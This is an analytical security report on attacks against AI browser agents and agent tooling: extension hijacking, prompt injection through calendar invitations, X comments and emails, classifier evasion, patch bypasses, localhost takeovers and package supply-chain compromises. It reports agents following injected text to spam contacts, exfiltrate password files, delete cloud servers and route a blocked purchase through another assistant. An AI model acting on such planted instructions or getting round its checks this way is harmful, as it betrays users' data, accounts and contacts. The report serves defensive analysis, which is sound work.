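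Chrome could open the trusted page for Google's Gemini assistant in an ordinary tab or a side panel. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* explains that an extension's code running inside the panel could use powers the extension didn't otherwise have, because Chrome treated the panel as a privileged part of the browser. According to Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker could, among other things, have turned on the camera and microphone without consent and read local files. The group reported the flaw in October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

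Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* describes an attack in which researchers sent Chrome the commands that Gemini would normally send, and Chrome carried them out. The commands never passed through the model, so a better-trained model would not have stopped the attack.

On the other four products, the researchers gave orders to the agent. Gal Weizman of Forever Security calls this "Prompt Forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection, which hides an instruction in something the agent reads. In Prompt Forcing, the attacker sends the agent a complete request through the channel meant for the user. Lee and colleagues did something very similar when they sent a forged request from a compromised renderer.

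Each product needed a slightly different approach. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, explains that Comet's agent trusted several of Perplexity's web addresses, including one for testing that had weaker protection than the main site. The test address normally redirected visitors to the main site, but the extension removed the redirect and inserted its code into the test page. In the demonstration, the agent opened the victim's email, summarised the last five messages and sent the summary to another address.

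The assistant in Microsoft's Edge has separate modes for thinking and acting. Weizman found a race condition (a flaw that depends on the exact timing of events) that let an extension insert a request while the assistant was switching modes and then restore the assistant's ability to act.

The table lists what the researchers say they could do in each product, and what the vendor paid them for reporting it.

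| Product | Control the agent | Read local files | Other access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | $600 |

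Only the Chrome and Edge flaws have CVE entries, and both vendors have fixed them. The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account. Nobody has reported a real attack of this kind.

The Chrome flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and the Edge flaw 4.2. Both attacks require the victim to have installed the malicious extension, so the scores probably differ because the Chrome flaw exposed files, the camera and the microphone. A score of 4.2 still seems low for control of an agent that can act on any website where the user is signed in.

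### What an extension gains from an agent

An extension with permission to change pages on every website is already dangerous without an agent. It can read the manager's email when she opens it and change what she sees on her bank's site. Controlling the agent may add little to what such an extension can reach, although it saves the attacker from writing separate code for each website. Access to local files, the camera and the microphone is a much bigger gain, because permission to change web pages doesn't give an ordinary extension any of these.

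The gain is also large for an extension with narrow permissions. If the extension can change only the assistant's own page, D(extension) covers one website, but I(extension) may include everything the assistant can do on every other website. A user who checks the permissions before installing the extension could not see this, because they describe only what the extension can do directly.

The browser-security company LayerX found that other extensions could give instructions to Anthropic's Chrome extension for Claude even if they had no special permissions, CyberScoop reports. When the Claude extension received a message from a script, it checked that the script was running in the right place but not whose script it was. Its developers had made almost the same mistake as the developers in Lee and colleagues' study, except that the forged message could come from another extension and didn't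 require a memory exploit.

In May 2026, Anthropic restricted which requests other extensions could send to Claude. But The Hacker News reported in July, on its *Browser Extension* news page, that an extension able to run a script on claude.ai could still start certain tasks involving the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Limiting the available tasks reduces the harm, but it doesn't establish who sent the request, and a task that reads someone's email is sensitive even if the attacker can't choose the wording.

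To solve this, the browser has to keep other extensions out of the page that the agent trusts, including any test version of that page. Chrome already stops extensions from altering its settings pages and the Chrome Web Store. Vendors could also have the agent take the user's requests from the browser's own interface instead of a web page, but they would then have to update the browser every time they changed that interface.

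### Getting the extension installed

BragJack works only if an extension is installed, which Clubic rightly describes as a serious limit. A web page can't start the attack on its own, whereas the attacks by Lee and colleagues need only a visit to a page and a working exploit. But attackers have got extensions onto many computers.

Zargarov's *AiFrame* describes a campaign of 30 Chrome extensions that posed as AI assistants, some under the names Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Together they had more than 260,000 users. Several carried the Chrome Web Store's "Featured" label, which makes an extension look more trustworthy. The extensions used the same code and servers, and when the store removed one, the others stayed available or the attackers republished it under a new name.

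These extensions read the text of whatever page the user was viewing and sent it to the attackers' servers, but they didn't take over a browser's built-in agent. Much of their behavior came from web pages that the attackers hosted and could change at any time, so the code that Google reviewed before listing them didn't determine how they would behave later. An extension built that way could start using BragJack's method long after its review, and the harmful part might be a single sentence addressed to the user's assistant.

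## Web pages that act through the agent without breaking the browser

An attacker can write instructions into a web page with almost no effort, and an agent that follows them can take many of the same actions as a malicious extension or a renderer exploit. The victim doesn't have to install anything, and the attacker doesn't need the skill to write an exploit. The damage depends on which other websites the agent can read and what it can do there.

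Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which lets the agent control web pages. Their test pages contained facts about someone called Alice. One page said that she liked cats, and a frame embedded in it (a smaller page from another website) said that she liked horses. If the agent mentioned horses when asked about Alice's animals, it had read the frame.

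| Product | Read frames from other sites | Read tabs from other sites | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
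| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The four configurations that didn't read frames from other sites also didn't read frames from the page's own site, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires. All eight could see pages as the signed-in user sees them, and two, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome, could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

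The column about tabs shows that Atlas in Agent Mode didn't read a second open tab. This is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that can open websites by itself doesn't need them to be open already.

### Carrying text from one site to another

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. Suppose Trudy's page embeds a page from another site, and Alice asks the agent for a summary. Trudy uses text on her page to tell the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and type the summary into a form on her page. The form submits itself, and Trudy's server receives the other site's content. The same-origin policy doesn't block this because no script on one site accesses the other.

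This version works only if the other site lets unrelated sites embed its pages and that site's cookies work inside someone else's page. Without the cookies, the frame shows only what a signed-out visitor sees. Many sites that hold private data fail at least one condition, so a third-party frame seldom contains secrets.

More worryingly, the attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a malicious frame stealing content from the page around it. The University of Washington compares this to an advertisement on an email site stealing from the user's messages. Neither precondition applies here, because the private page is the one the user opened. The attacker only needs a frame on that page, which advertisers can buy on many sites.

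The researchers used a simplified prompt injection. They found none that worked on Gemini, Claude or Comet, but they didn't try hard because they were studying what happens after an injection succeeds. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection. The demonstration did lack one, but OpenAI's reason doesn't address the finding that nothing else in Atlas stopped the theft once the model followed the page's instructions.

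Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity hadn't replied by the time of the paper. Trail of Bits didn't name the products it attacked because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now. In their April FAQ, which is milder, they advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

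### What an agent can't do and what its model won't do

The table records what each agent did, which may be less than it could do. A better-written injection might succeed if the model has another site's content but does not use it, but no wording on a web page can succeed if the browser's code never gives the model that content.

In Firefox, the limit is in the code. When the user clicks a button, the browser writes a prompt that contains the page's text but leaves out any frames. The prompt is visible in the chat window, so the researchers could check what the model received. In Claude, Gemini and Comet, the limit is in the model's behavior. They typed into pages when the user asked but refused when the instruction came from the page, so the model was declining to use an ability it had.

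Other cases are harder to classify. Copilot's output stated that nothing in the page suggested a frame. Edge may never pass frames to the model, or the model may receive them and leave them out of its output. An agent's description of itself is weak evidence for either explanation. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included frame content in early trials and later stopped. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect a restriction in the model, although OpenAI could also have changed the software between the trials.

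The researchers retried each refused request at least three times in new chats, but repeated refusals don't prove that an agent will never comply. An agent that complied 20% of the time would still refuse three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The products also change quickly. Gemini couldn't type into pages until an update during the study.

Reading the code is the surest way to find out whether an agent's checks depend on the model's decisions. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* analyzes the extension that receives commands from Perplexity's servers and carries them out on web pages. The function that passes on each command contains two checks marked "Hard Boundary". Because the checks are in that function, they apply whatever the model decides.

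### False facts in the agent's memory

A page can also affect an agent's later answers without giving it any instruction. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked. It listed seven that had appeared in earlier chats and on test pages from different sites. An attacker who controlled one of those pages could have added false facts to the list.

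In a more harmful case, a user visits a phishing site that imitates her bank. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time, but when she asks for the bank's phone number weeks later, it finds the false one in its memory, with no record of the page it came from.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that a single click by the user or the agent also let attackers add false entries to the browser history. Agents later treated these entries as facts about the user. In Zenity's demonstrations, the false entries led Gemini to delete running servers from a victim's Amazon cloud account and Atlas to give the attacker access to a private code repository. The entries stay until the user clears the history.

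### From a calendar invitation to local files

On 3 March, Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, announced PleaseFix, a family of attacks on agentic browsers. One of them, described in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, uses a calendar invitation to steal files from the victim's computer.

Browsers can display local files at addresses that begin with file://. In an ordinary browser, the user has to decide to open one. Comet's agent could also open them when it judged that a task required it.

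Suppose the attacker invites the office manager to a job interview. The top of the invitation looks normal, but after many blank lines the attacker has added text telling the agent that the usual accept button is broken and that it must visit a certain website to accept. Zenity had extracted Comet's standing instructions and copied the format they use for internal reminders, to make the text look more authoritative.

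When the manager asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent visits the attacker's site. The site presents the rest of the process as a treasure hunt through the computer's folders. The agent finds a file of passwords and sends its contents to the attacker's site by opening a URL that includes them. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after the data had been sent. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

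Zenity calls the technique "intent collision". The hostile text presents each harmful step as something the user's task requires, so the agent has no obvious point where it must choose between the user's task and the attacker's.

The company calls the attack "zero-click", but the manager still has to give Comet a task that leads it to the invitation. Accepting a meeting is, however, the sort of task people use such a browser for.

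Zenity developed the invitation with two accounts of its own, one as attacker and one as victim. An attacker can do the same and send the real victim only the finished version. This makes watching for failed attempts less useful, because most of the failures happen in the attacker's own accounts. Perplexity might notice them there, but the victim's employer couldn't. Zenity says practicing this way can make an attack reliable, but doesn't report how often the final version worked.

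### One block and two ways around it

Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a fix that blocks the agent, but not the user, from opening file addresses, regardless of the model's output. Four days later, Zenity got past the block by putting the prefix normally used to view a page's source code in front of the address. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it two days later, 114 days after the first report.

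A later summary by Zenity also describes a bypass of the second patch, which added an ending that made the address look like a PDF or a web page. Zenity reported this one too, but the summary doesn't mention a fix.

Text on a web page can't override a rule enforced in code, but what the rule forbids still has to be specified correctly. Browsers accept several spellings of the same address, and Perplexity's filter recognised only some of them. A list of permitted address types would probably be safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would block any spelling that nobody had thought of.

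The block also covers only files. Zenity used the same kind of invitation to reach the unlocked browser extension of 1Password, a password manager. The agent could then take over the victim's account, including every stored password.

### WhatsApp messages and an Amazon order

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* described two attacks on Atlas, which Zenity considered the best-protected agentic browser it had tested. Both began with a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment sent the agent to a site Zenity controlled.

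In the first attack, Atlas then opened WhatsApp's website, where the user was signed in, and sent a phishing message to every contact. To the recipients, the message came from someone they knew. Atlas had four protections that might have prevented this, and each depended on a judgement that the researchers could influence:

| Protection | Weakness that Zenity found |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for malicious pages | It judged one screenful at a time, so instructions spread over several screens never looked bad enough |
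| Another classifier looked for prompt injection | It was much less sensitive to Hebrew than to English |
| A check asked whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site | It ran when the agent travelled to the site, not when the agent was already there |
| The standing instructions told the model to ask before sending a message | The hostile text claimed that the user had already agreed |

The researchers found the first weakness by accident, when they noticed that Atlas was more likely to continue on a laptop than on a larger monitor. A small screen shows less of a page at once, so each part the classifier saw contained less for it to flag.

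In the second attack, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but a coded limit stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. After a couple of days of failed attempts, the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and bought a tablet, though it told the user to expect an Xbox.

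In the notation used earlier, the rule had removed the purchase from D(Atlas) but left it in I(Atlas), because Rufus would make it on request. A limit on a button protects a purchase only if every other way to make it has the same limit. Amazon could have required the customer to confirm the new address somewhere no agent controls, which would have protected her from both agents.

OpenAI received the report on 11 January and acknowledged it on 17 February. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the flaws were still unpatched. Zenity argues that there is no bug to fix, because the browser is meant to read content and act on it. That is true of the attack as a whole, but OpenAI could still fix parts of it, for example by running its sensitive-site check before every action instead of only when the browser arrives at a site.

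### Running scripts through Claude

Claude for Chrome can run its own JavaScript inside any open page, which none of the other agents in the seven-browser study could do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered this the most dangerous capability they found. In their test, instructions in an embedded frame led Claude to change the text of the surrounding page, although the user had to confirm first.

Zenity turned this ability into a full attack. As SecurityWeek describes it, the victim receives an email with hidden text and asks Claude to summarise recent messages. Claude would normally refuse to run an openly malicious script, so the attacker uses the hidden text to tell it to load a harmless-looking software package that contains the attacker's code. The code runs in the victim's signed-in session, copies her email and shares her Google Drive with the attacker. The agent can also forward password-reset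 codes from Slack and X, which gives the attacker those accounts too.

This attack starts with content the agent reads and ends with code running inside a web page, with the website's permissions rather than the computer's. The same-origin policy would normally keep the attacker's script out of Gmail, but here Claude put the script there.

Zenity says the attack worked even in the mode that asks the user before acting. Anthropic received the reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative". The reports predate Opus 5, so they don't show whether the emails would still work on the newest model.

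### Why simple injections failed in other tests

These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose hidden instructions always failed when the task took several actions. Zenity's attacks involved many actions, including opening sites, searching folders and sending messages.

The difference probably comes mostly from effort. Lee and colleagues made exploratory attempts while studying forged messages from a compromised renderer. Zenity repeatedly rewrote its text for one product, studied how that product's filters worked, and built websites that made each step seem necessary. A plain page of instructions that worked on Comet failed immediately on Atlas. The products also differed, since Lee and colleagues tested open-source browsers and extensions.

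Neither set of results gives a success rate. A few successful demonstrations are enough to show that a long injection can work, even if a handful of other attempts fail.

Demonstrations are also weak evidence of how often real attackers use the method, and they can distort attempts to count attacks. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the spamming of WhatsApp contacts as harm to users and communities, but also describes the attack as a proof of concept by researchers. An estimate of how many people had been attacked that relied on such entries would count conference presentations as real attacks.

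### Reaching services on the user's own machine

Many programs on a developer's computer offer their functions through a small web server that only that computer can contact, at an address called localhost. Examples include database tools, programs that run models, and agents themselves. The people who write these programs often leave out a login because they assume that anything that can reach the server is already trusted.

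A web page can sometimes reach an agent's local server, because the page's scripts run in a browser on the same computer. The browser's same-origin policy usually stops a script from reading another server's reply, but still lets it send many kinds of request. An attacker may not need the reply if the request itself starts a task.

When BrowserOS moved its user's requests to a local server, web pages no longer needed a renderer exploit to forge tasks. The extensions could rely on the browser process to label the sender of each message, but the local server couldn't, so it needed its own way to tell the task panel from a web page.

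### AutoJack

A page that reaches a badly protected local service may be able to run programs on the computer. Microsoft (2026) described such an attack, called AutoJack, in June. It affected development versions of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building and testing groups of agents. AutoGen Studio could start tool servers on request, through a WebSocket, which is a connection that lets a page and a server exchange messages continuously. Three weaknesses combined:

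1. The service accepted connections only if they appeared to come from a page on localhost. Microsoft says that a page opened by an agent on the same machine passed this check.
2. The login system skipped this part of the program, because its developers expected the connection code to check for itself. It never did, so turning on GitHub login protected the rest of the program but not this service.
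3. The request contained the command for starting the tool server, and AutoGen Studio ran whatever command it received.

In Microsoft's demonstration, a developer gave a web-summarising agent the address of a hostile page. The agent opened the page, the page's script contacted AutoGen Studio, and a calculator program opened on the developer's screen. An attacker could have run a more harmful program with the developer's permissions.

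The model only had to open that page for the agent's browser to deliver AutoJack's hostile script. Training the model to ignore injected text would not have stopped the final steps, because they relied on that script and not on the model following instructions on the page.

Microsoft's account of the first weakness is hard to accept as written. A browser tells a server which website a script came from, not which computer the browser is running on. Microsoft says the check would have stopped a hostile page in the developer's own browser. The agent's browser runs on the same machine, so the check should have stopped the page there too. Microsoft calls its test "a controlled local proof of concept". If the hostile page was served from localhost, that would explain why it passed the check.

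Microsoft lists agents that can run code among those at risk. Such an agent can run a program that, unlike a browser, can give any website as its origin. The missing login is the more serious fault, because requiring a secret that the page doesn't have would have stopped the attack in either case.

Microsoft also says that the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-release versions there, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. An ordinary installation gives users the stable version, 0.4.2.2, which doesn't contain the code, so probably few people were exposed. In June, however, the pre-releases were still available, and the fix existed only in the source code on GitHub. The fix stores the command on the server under a one-time identifier, so that a web page can't supply its own command, and it requires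 a login.

Microsoft knew of no real attacks. It expects the same pattern in other agent tools and recommends running the agent's browser under a separate user account or in a container.

### When the agent visits localhost itself

Blocking a web page's scripts from reaching localhost isn't enough if the agent can open localhost pages itself. An agent that follows a hostile page's instructions may open a local database tool in a browser tab and click its buttons, as a person could. The tool's own page then sends the requests, so they pass an origin check.

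Zenity demonstrated this on three products under the name Agent127. Comet opened local pages freely, and the researchers used it to take control of the machine through Ollama and Open WebUI, a web interface for local models. Gemini in Chrome and the agent in Edge had protections against opening local pages, but the researchers bypassed both. They used Gemini to take control of the machine through a Jupyter notebook, a page that runs code, and used the Edge agent to corrupt a database. Atlas blocks its agent from localhost by design.

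This may not matter much for the office manager, whose laptop probably has few such tools, but programmers have many and are among the people most likely to use agents.

### Tools that a website offers

Agents often click through pages built for people, which is slow and forces them to read a lot of irrelevant text. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website offer functions directly to the browser's agent. A shop could provide a tool that searches its catalogue, and the agent would call it with a few words instead of finding the search box.

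This could reduce how much the agent has to read on an honest site. But it also gives a hostile site two more places to put text for the model, because the site writes both the tool's description and its results. The description can also be false. A tool described as checking a delivery date might place an order, and the agent would have no page to compare with the description.

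## Packages and tool servers that run hostile code beside the agent

A tool that a website offers through WebMCP runs inside the web page, under the browser's restrictions. Packages and local tool servers usually run as ordinary programs under the user's account, so those restrictions don't apply to them.

### When the code runs

Some packages run code through a script during installation, even if they are never used. Others run code only when a program imports them, or loads them into its own process. In May 2026, attackers published a harmful version of mistralai, a Python library for using Mistral's models, in a campaign that also hit over 170 npm packages. LiteLLM (2026), which makes an open-source gateway that connects applications to many companies' models, was unaffected because the malware ran only on import and LiteLLM's software never imports that library.

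A package can also leave a startup file in Python's library folder. Python runs this file every time it starts, whichever program the user runs. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes such a file in a malicious release of LiteLLM.

The harness starts a local tool server by running a command stored in the harness's configuration. MCP's development kit runs whatever command it receives, and OX Security reported this as a flaw, CVE-2026-30623, in April 2026. According to LiteLLM (2026), an attacker needed a valid key to exploit the flaw in LiteLLM's product. More generally, anyone who can edit an agent's list of tool servers can run programs on the agent's machine, much as the hostile page did in the AutoJack demonstration. If the list specifies the latest version of a server, the harness can fetch new code the next time it starts, without anyone deciding to install it.

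### What the code finds

A package that the harness imports has the same access as a PDF library loaded into the harness's process. It can also read the conversation so far, change text before it reaches the model, or change the model's reply before the harness acts on it. In the earlier notation, D(package) is as large as D(harness), so an attacker can take the office manager's mail without involving the model.

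An installation script or a local tool server normally runs under the same user account as the harness, so it can open the files where agents keep their logins and past sessions. It can't read the harness's variables directly, because it is a separate process. A tool server also holds any credential the user gave it, and its output routinely goes to the model.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malware in one release tried to steal the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, along with expected targets such as cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser cookies and shell history.

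### An audit of an agent's own code

A fault can spread further inside an agent if the agent's parts share the same permissions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, argue that this is the case in agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. The code that builds the prompt, reads the model's reply, runs tools, loads add-ons, writes to memory and checks permissions all has the user's full rights, so a bug in any part can expose the shell, the files and the stored passwords. The researchers did not test this claim, but it fits how operating systems work, since they normally grant rights to a whole process and not to parts of it.

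To examine where OpenClaw's bugs were, they collected all 602 security advisories the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They dropped 130 because they couldn't find the fix and 26 because there was no JavaScript or TypeScript code to scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical and 134 were high severity. The largest group, 77 advisories, described bugs that let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 were path traversals and 30 were command injections.

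Most of these are familiar software faults, and even a model that refused every harmful request wouldn't prevent them. In one case, OpenClaw copied the name of a working folder into the model's standing instructions, so whoever named the folder could write part of those instructions.

The researchers also tested whether tools that search source code for known patterns could find such bugs. They used the 229 advisories published before April to write new rules for two popular tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, then tried the rules on the 217 published later.

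| Tool | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The scoring was generous because a tool got credit for any warning in a file that the repair later changed, even if the warning was about something else. On the full OpenClaw code in June, each tool produced about 3,500 to 3,800 warnings. The researchers inspected 50 and found that 6 (12%) were correct. They had spread this sample across the different rules, and it contained no correct warnings from the rules that produced the most, so the share across all warnings could be even lower. One of the six correct warnings concerned a sandbox that was off by default.

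The 602 advisories show how many ways there are to make a mistake in code with this much authority. The count isn't evidence that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors, because the audit covers only one program and popular projects attract more bug hunters than obscure ones. A malicious package running in the same process can do harm without exploiting any of the reported mistakes.

### Malware that searched with the victim's own agent

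Developers download Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, about 4.6 million times a week. According to Snyk, an attacker altered the project's automated build on 24 August 2025 so that it sent the attacker the token for publishing Nx on npm. On 26 August, the attacker used the token to publish harmful versions. Kurmi (2025), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the first appeared at about 22:32 UTC and that the packages stayed available for just over five hours.

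The malware ran from an installation script. According to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025), it looked for access tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. It also checked whether the developer had installed the command-line agent for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the agent with a prompt to list the sensitive files on the machine. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) adds that the malware started the agents with a setting that turned off their built-in protections. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* puts the losses at thousands of developer credentials.

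This is a mixed chain, but the agent gave the attacker less than in the attacks through a compromised renderer. A renderer can't open the user's files, so an attacker who controls one gains a lot by giving orders to the agent. Here, the installation script could already read everything in the developer's account. The agent mainly saved the attacker from having to list in advance where each kind of secret might be, and the search was done by a program that the developer had installed on purpose. The attacker would gain more if the agent were also connected to services that leave no usable password on the disk, such as a mail account on the vendor's servers.

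The prompt seemed to come from the user, as a forged request from a renderer does, but the model could still refuse to search for wallets and keys.

### One line in a mail server

The postmark-mcp tool server let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial delivery service. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it was a copy of the original library and that an independent developer uploaded it to npm on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0.16 added a line that blind-copied every message to the developer's address.

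The first fifteen versions of the package did only what was advertised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the harmful update to 17 September. If that date and the release date are right, the package was harmless for only two days. Koi Security, the company that found the change, published its report on 25 September, and the developer later deleted the package. By then people had downloaded it 1,643 times, including the clean versions. Nobody has established how many emails the developer received.

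The model wrote an ordinary email, the harness passed on an ordinary tool call, and the server then added the extra address. The Stack describes the line as an instruction to agents to copy the messages, but the model played no part in the copying. If the office manager had asked to approve each email before the agent sent it, the approval window would have shown only the recipient she expected.

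An ordinary mail library with the same line could steal a conventional program's email in the same way. Using an agent changes who installs such software and how much passes through it. People connect tool servers so that an agent can handle whatever mail a task requires, and they may never check much of that mail themselves.

### A release that installed another agent

Cline is a programming agent with a command-line version on npm. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 on 17 February 2026. The release added an installation script that installed OpenClaw for the whole machine. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) confirms that the rest of the package matched the previous version and that the copy of OpenClaw was genuine.

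About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded the release in the eight hours before its removal. The sources describe no theft from them. But having OpenClaw on a computer without knowing it is risky, because the project was then publishing several security advisories a day and users won't update a program they don't know they have.

An agent may also have supplied the token. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how Cline used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could give this agent instructions by filing a report. The agent had no publishing token, but it ran in the same build service as the jobs that had one, and those jobs reused files from a shared cache. By planting files in that cache, an attacker could take over the nightly release job and steal its tokens. These tokens were meant for test releases, but npm and the two extension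 marketplaces gave them the same rights as tokens for real releases.

The flaw was open from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. LWN (2026) relays an account by the company grith.ai that the attacker used it to get the token. If that is right, he took the token at least eight days before he used it, and the token still worked after the flaw was fixed.

### LiteLLM, twice in one year

A gateway such as LiteLLM is an attractive target because it holds its operator's keys to several model providers and handles every prompt and reply. Socket, a company that monitors packages, puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week.

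On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two harmful versions of the LiteLLM gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in the company's build process that attackers had compromised earlier. The attackers apparently uploaded the packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the gateway's code, and 1.82.8 added a startup file that ran with any Python program.

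LiteLLM warned that people could have received these versions indirectly, through an agent framework or tool server that depends on LiteLLM. Document loaders create the same inherited exposure. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the 40-minute March attack to 2,488 corporate domains. A company's domain can appear in such an archive even if the attackers never entered its systems, so the count is an upper estimate of the damage.

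The company then rebuilt its release process, and on 21 October that process "built, signed and published" a harmful version 1.107.0. The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and container images with the malware were available as late as 14:20.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of what caused the attack, which replaced an earlier account that blamed leaked logs. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to a test installation of the company's agent platform. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there.

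The agents on this platform needed a token to propose code changes, but the one they had belonged to an owner of the whole organisation and gave full access to every repository. The attacker used it to obtain two engineers' tokens, then started the release with one and approved it with the other. A token that could only propose changes would have given him far less access. The agents contributed to this attack through an ordinary breach of least privilege, which didn't require the model to do anything wrong.

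The malware also tried to copy the provider keys stored in the gateway's database. According to the security company Wiz, the harmful version had about 49,000 downloads, and within four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Both attacks seem to have aimed at theft. Code inside a gateway could also have altered the tool calls passing through it, as a malicious API router can, but there is no mention of this in these accounts.

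### An archive fetched while the program runs

Some dependencies never appear on a list of packages. Docling, an open-source library that turns documents into text for AI applications, can use a text-recognition program called EasyOCR. Docling downloads EasyOCR's trained model files as a ZIP archive when needed.

Before version 2.91.0, Docling unpacked the archive without checking the names of the files inside. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44017* (2026) describes this as a path traversal flaw that, like the one in Unstructured, could let an attacker run code. The attacker has to control the archive's source or intercept the download, so a supplier can't exploit the flaw by sending an invoice. This probably explains why its severity is 7.5 and not higher.

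Locking Docling to one version doesn't prevent this, because the locked version still downloads whatever archive the server provides that day. The fix stops the archive from writing outside its folder, but checking file names can't show that the archive is the one EasyOCR's developers made. To verify that, the operator needs a known hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The operator can download the models once, check the hash, and then run the parser with no network access and no permission to change its own code.

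### Packages that exist only because a model named them

A language model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist because its name sounds plausible. An attacker can give popular models common programming tasks, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish malware under those names. An agent that later invents one of the names and tries to install the package will install the malware.

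Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages in the hope that someone will mistype a name. Registering package names that a model invents may work better, because many people use the same model and it can repeat the same mistake for all of them. Suppose a model invents one particular name in 1 of every 10,000 installations, and its users' agents install a million packages a day. Agents would then try to install that package about 100 times a day.

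A harness can check whether a package exists before installing it, but this catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. Checking the package's age and number of users is better, though an attacker can inflate the downloads and wait for the package to age. The safest rule is to have a person approve any package the project hasn't used before. The office manager's agent would then have to ask her before installing its spreadsheet converter, and she'd need some way to tell a good converter from a bad one.

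### Which controls would have worked

Developers have four common controls against harmful packages. They can pin versions, so that an installation gets exactly the release they chose earlier. They can also wait before adopting new releases, block installation scripts, and require provenance, which is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a package. The last four columns of the table are inferred from how each attack worked.

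| Incident | Time available | Pinned to an earlier version | Waiting one day | Blocking installation scripts | Requiring provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | Just over 5 hours | Protected | Protected | Protected | Probably protected |
| postmark-mcp | At least 8 days | Protected | No help | No help | No help |
| Cline | About 8 hours | Protected | Protected | Protected | Probably protected |
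| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes | Protected | Protected | No help | Probably protected |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Protected | Protected | No help | Only with a check of the source's name |

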